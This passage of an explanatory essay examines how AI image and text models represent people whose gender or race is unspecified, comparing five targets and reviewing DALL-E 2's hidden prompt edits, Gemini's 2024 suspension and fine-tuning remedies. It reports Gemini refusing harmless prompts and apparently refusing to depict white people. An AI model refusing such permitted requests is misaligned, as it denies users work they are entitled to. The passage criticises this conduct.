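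Résumés without a name fell between those with men's names and those with women's names, so the model didn't treat an unspecified applicant as a man. The inequality came from what the model associated with each gender, so it reflects a stereotype rather than a default. There is no direct evidence that a default causes unequal treatment. A suitable experiment would give a model incomplete applications, vary whether they state the applicant's group, and check whether the decisions are worse for applicants who don't match its default.

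### Five answers to an open request

If a model shouldn't fall back on its default, it needs another way to treat a person whose social category isn't specified. The table applies five possible ways to three prompts.

| Target | "a doctor" | "a 1940s German soldier" | "a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Half women, whatever the profession looks like | Half women and mostly not white, which is wrong | Depends on which groups are on the list |
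| Population shares | Copies one country's profession, including past exclusion | Works only if the population is the army of the time | About 11% white for the world, far more for the United States |
| Shares fitted to context | Needs a place and a date | Almost all white men | Has almost no context to fit |
| Neutral answer | Easy in English text, hard in a portrait | Easy in text, hard in a portrait | Easy in text, hard in a portrait |
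| Question to the user | Helps if the choice matters | Unnecessary | Practical for one picture, not for thousands |

Giving every group an equal share still requires someone to choose the groups. AlDahoul and his colleagues merged East and Southeast Asian people into one of six racial categories, so an equal split gives these two groups together 17% of the images. With FairFace's original seven categories, they would get 29%. The study also counted only two genders, so an equal split by gender gives nonbinary people no images.

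Matching population shares can be less conservative than it seems. Glickman and Sharot cite US figures in which men are 44.3% of financial managers, so images that matched those figures would mostly show women. The right mix also depends on the picture's purpose. A documentary about a hospital in 1950 should show who worked there. A careers brochure might reasonably show more women or minorities than a profession has now, since seeing people like oneself in a job can encourage someone to pursue it.

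A target stated as shares, such as 50% women, applies to a system's output as a whole, so a single portrait of a white male doctor doesn't violate it. Context, however, can make a single image wrong.

A neutral answer avoids choosing a population, and the 2024 experiment on Google searches offers some support for answering this way. The text that participants found was much less gendered than the images, and people who read it had no stronger gender associations than people who had searched for unrelated things. But neutral wording can hide a preference that remains in the model, and Spanish and French often require a choice of gender.

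Asking the user respects their wishes but leaves the decision to someone who also has defaults. Evidence is missing on whom users would choose and how soon the question would annoy them.

For text, leaving the category open is usually the best of the five options. For images, context should determine the category when it can. When the context doesn't indicate one, as with "a person", varied results with a published target seem better than a hidden default, even though no choice of population is neutral.

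### DALL-E 2 and Gemini

*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a change OpenAI made in July 2022 so that the model's images of people would better reflect the world's population. The change applies to prompts, such as "firefighter", that mention a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users became 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, but it must have been about 8% or lower for a twelvefold rise to be possible. The evaluation doesn't show how closely the images matched the world's population.

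OpenAI didn't explain how it had diversified DALL-E 2's images of people, so users worked it out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A spokesperson told the magazine that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, weighted to match the world's population. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" because it did not change the culture behind the training data.

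OpenAI's rule applies when a prompt doesn't mention race or gender, but a prompt such as "a 1940s German soldier" can imply both without naming either. Google ran into this problem in February 2024, when it suspended Gemini's generation of images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that such responses were "completely unacceptable", according to NPR (2024).

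In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) admitted that some images were inaccurate or even offensive. He gave two causes, which Engadget reported in *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

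These failures need different remedies. To avoid the error with the soldiers, a model needs to consider the context of the request. A model that refuses to draw a white person on request breaks a simpler rule, which is to use the category the user states. Neither failure shows that a model is wrong to vary the people it depicts when the prompt says only "a person".

The two companies' current aims are unclear. OpenAI's 2026 system cards give no relevant figures, and in January 2026 both companies' image generators mostly depicted white people, which matches neither equal shares nor the world's population.

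### Changing the data, the captions or the model

Developers can create a default while trying to fix something else. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that filtering the training data sometimes led the models to draw more men and fewer women, and that the company developed a correction. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that the filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women. Partly for this reason, OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less selective for DALL-E 3, but the output still showed mostly men.

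The choice of training data matters. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* cites a comparison of 131 CLIP models in which the training dataset and how developers filtered it predicted bias better than the model's size or design.

Captions could name everyone's category or no one's. Either rule would remove the effect of naming only some people's categories, but not the effect of some groups appearing more often than others, which is much larger in captions like COCO's. Labeling everyone would also give models like CLIP many more examples of "white" as a word for people, but annotators would have to guess race from appearance, and some guesses would be wrong.

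In 2023, Laura Cabello and colleagues tried a version of the "no one" approach for gender by giving image-text models gender-neutral pretraining, which reduced differences between groups in later tasks. Comparable evidence for race, or for captions that name everyone, seems to be missing.

Editing embeddings has worked poorly, and one method left a model wrong about both genders instead of one. Fine-tuning an image generator has worked better. AlDahoul and his colleagues fine-tuned 12 versions of Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, on generated pictures of 21 professions. For each request, their system picks a version at random, in proportions the user can set. With equal proportions, "a photo of a person" gave nearly equal numbers of each race and gender. The system also worked for words that weren't in the training prompts, such as "intelligent",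 for which the original model had drawn mostly men.

However, a random pick ignores context. If the system worked equally well for "a 1940s German soldier", only one soldier in 12 would be a white man unless the user changed the target. Random selection also changes who appears without necessarily changing how the model portrays them. The original model gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards and traditional clothes. AlDahoul and colleagues needed a separate version, trained on varied photographs, to reduce the average similarity among Middle Eastern faces from 0.61 to 0.41.

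Prompt rewriting is easier because it doesn't change the generator. In the same study, a method that used GPT-4 also greatly reduced the racial and gender imbalances. Results elsewhere are more mixed. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), refined prompts often produced group scenes and a wider range of skin tones, but the images for "furious" still showed only men. Rewriting a prompt may therefore change little beyond what the new prompt specifies.

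Automated measures can also give a false impression of progress. Across three versions of the image generator Midjourney, the automatically measured difference in attractiveness between generated and photographed people fell from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.77 and then 0.36. But when Alvero and colleagues asked people to rate the faces on a seven-point scale, the difference grew from 0.97 points to 1.57 and then 1.62.
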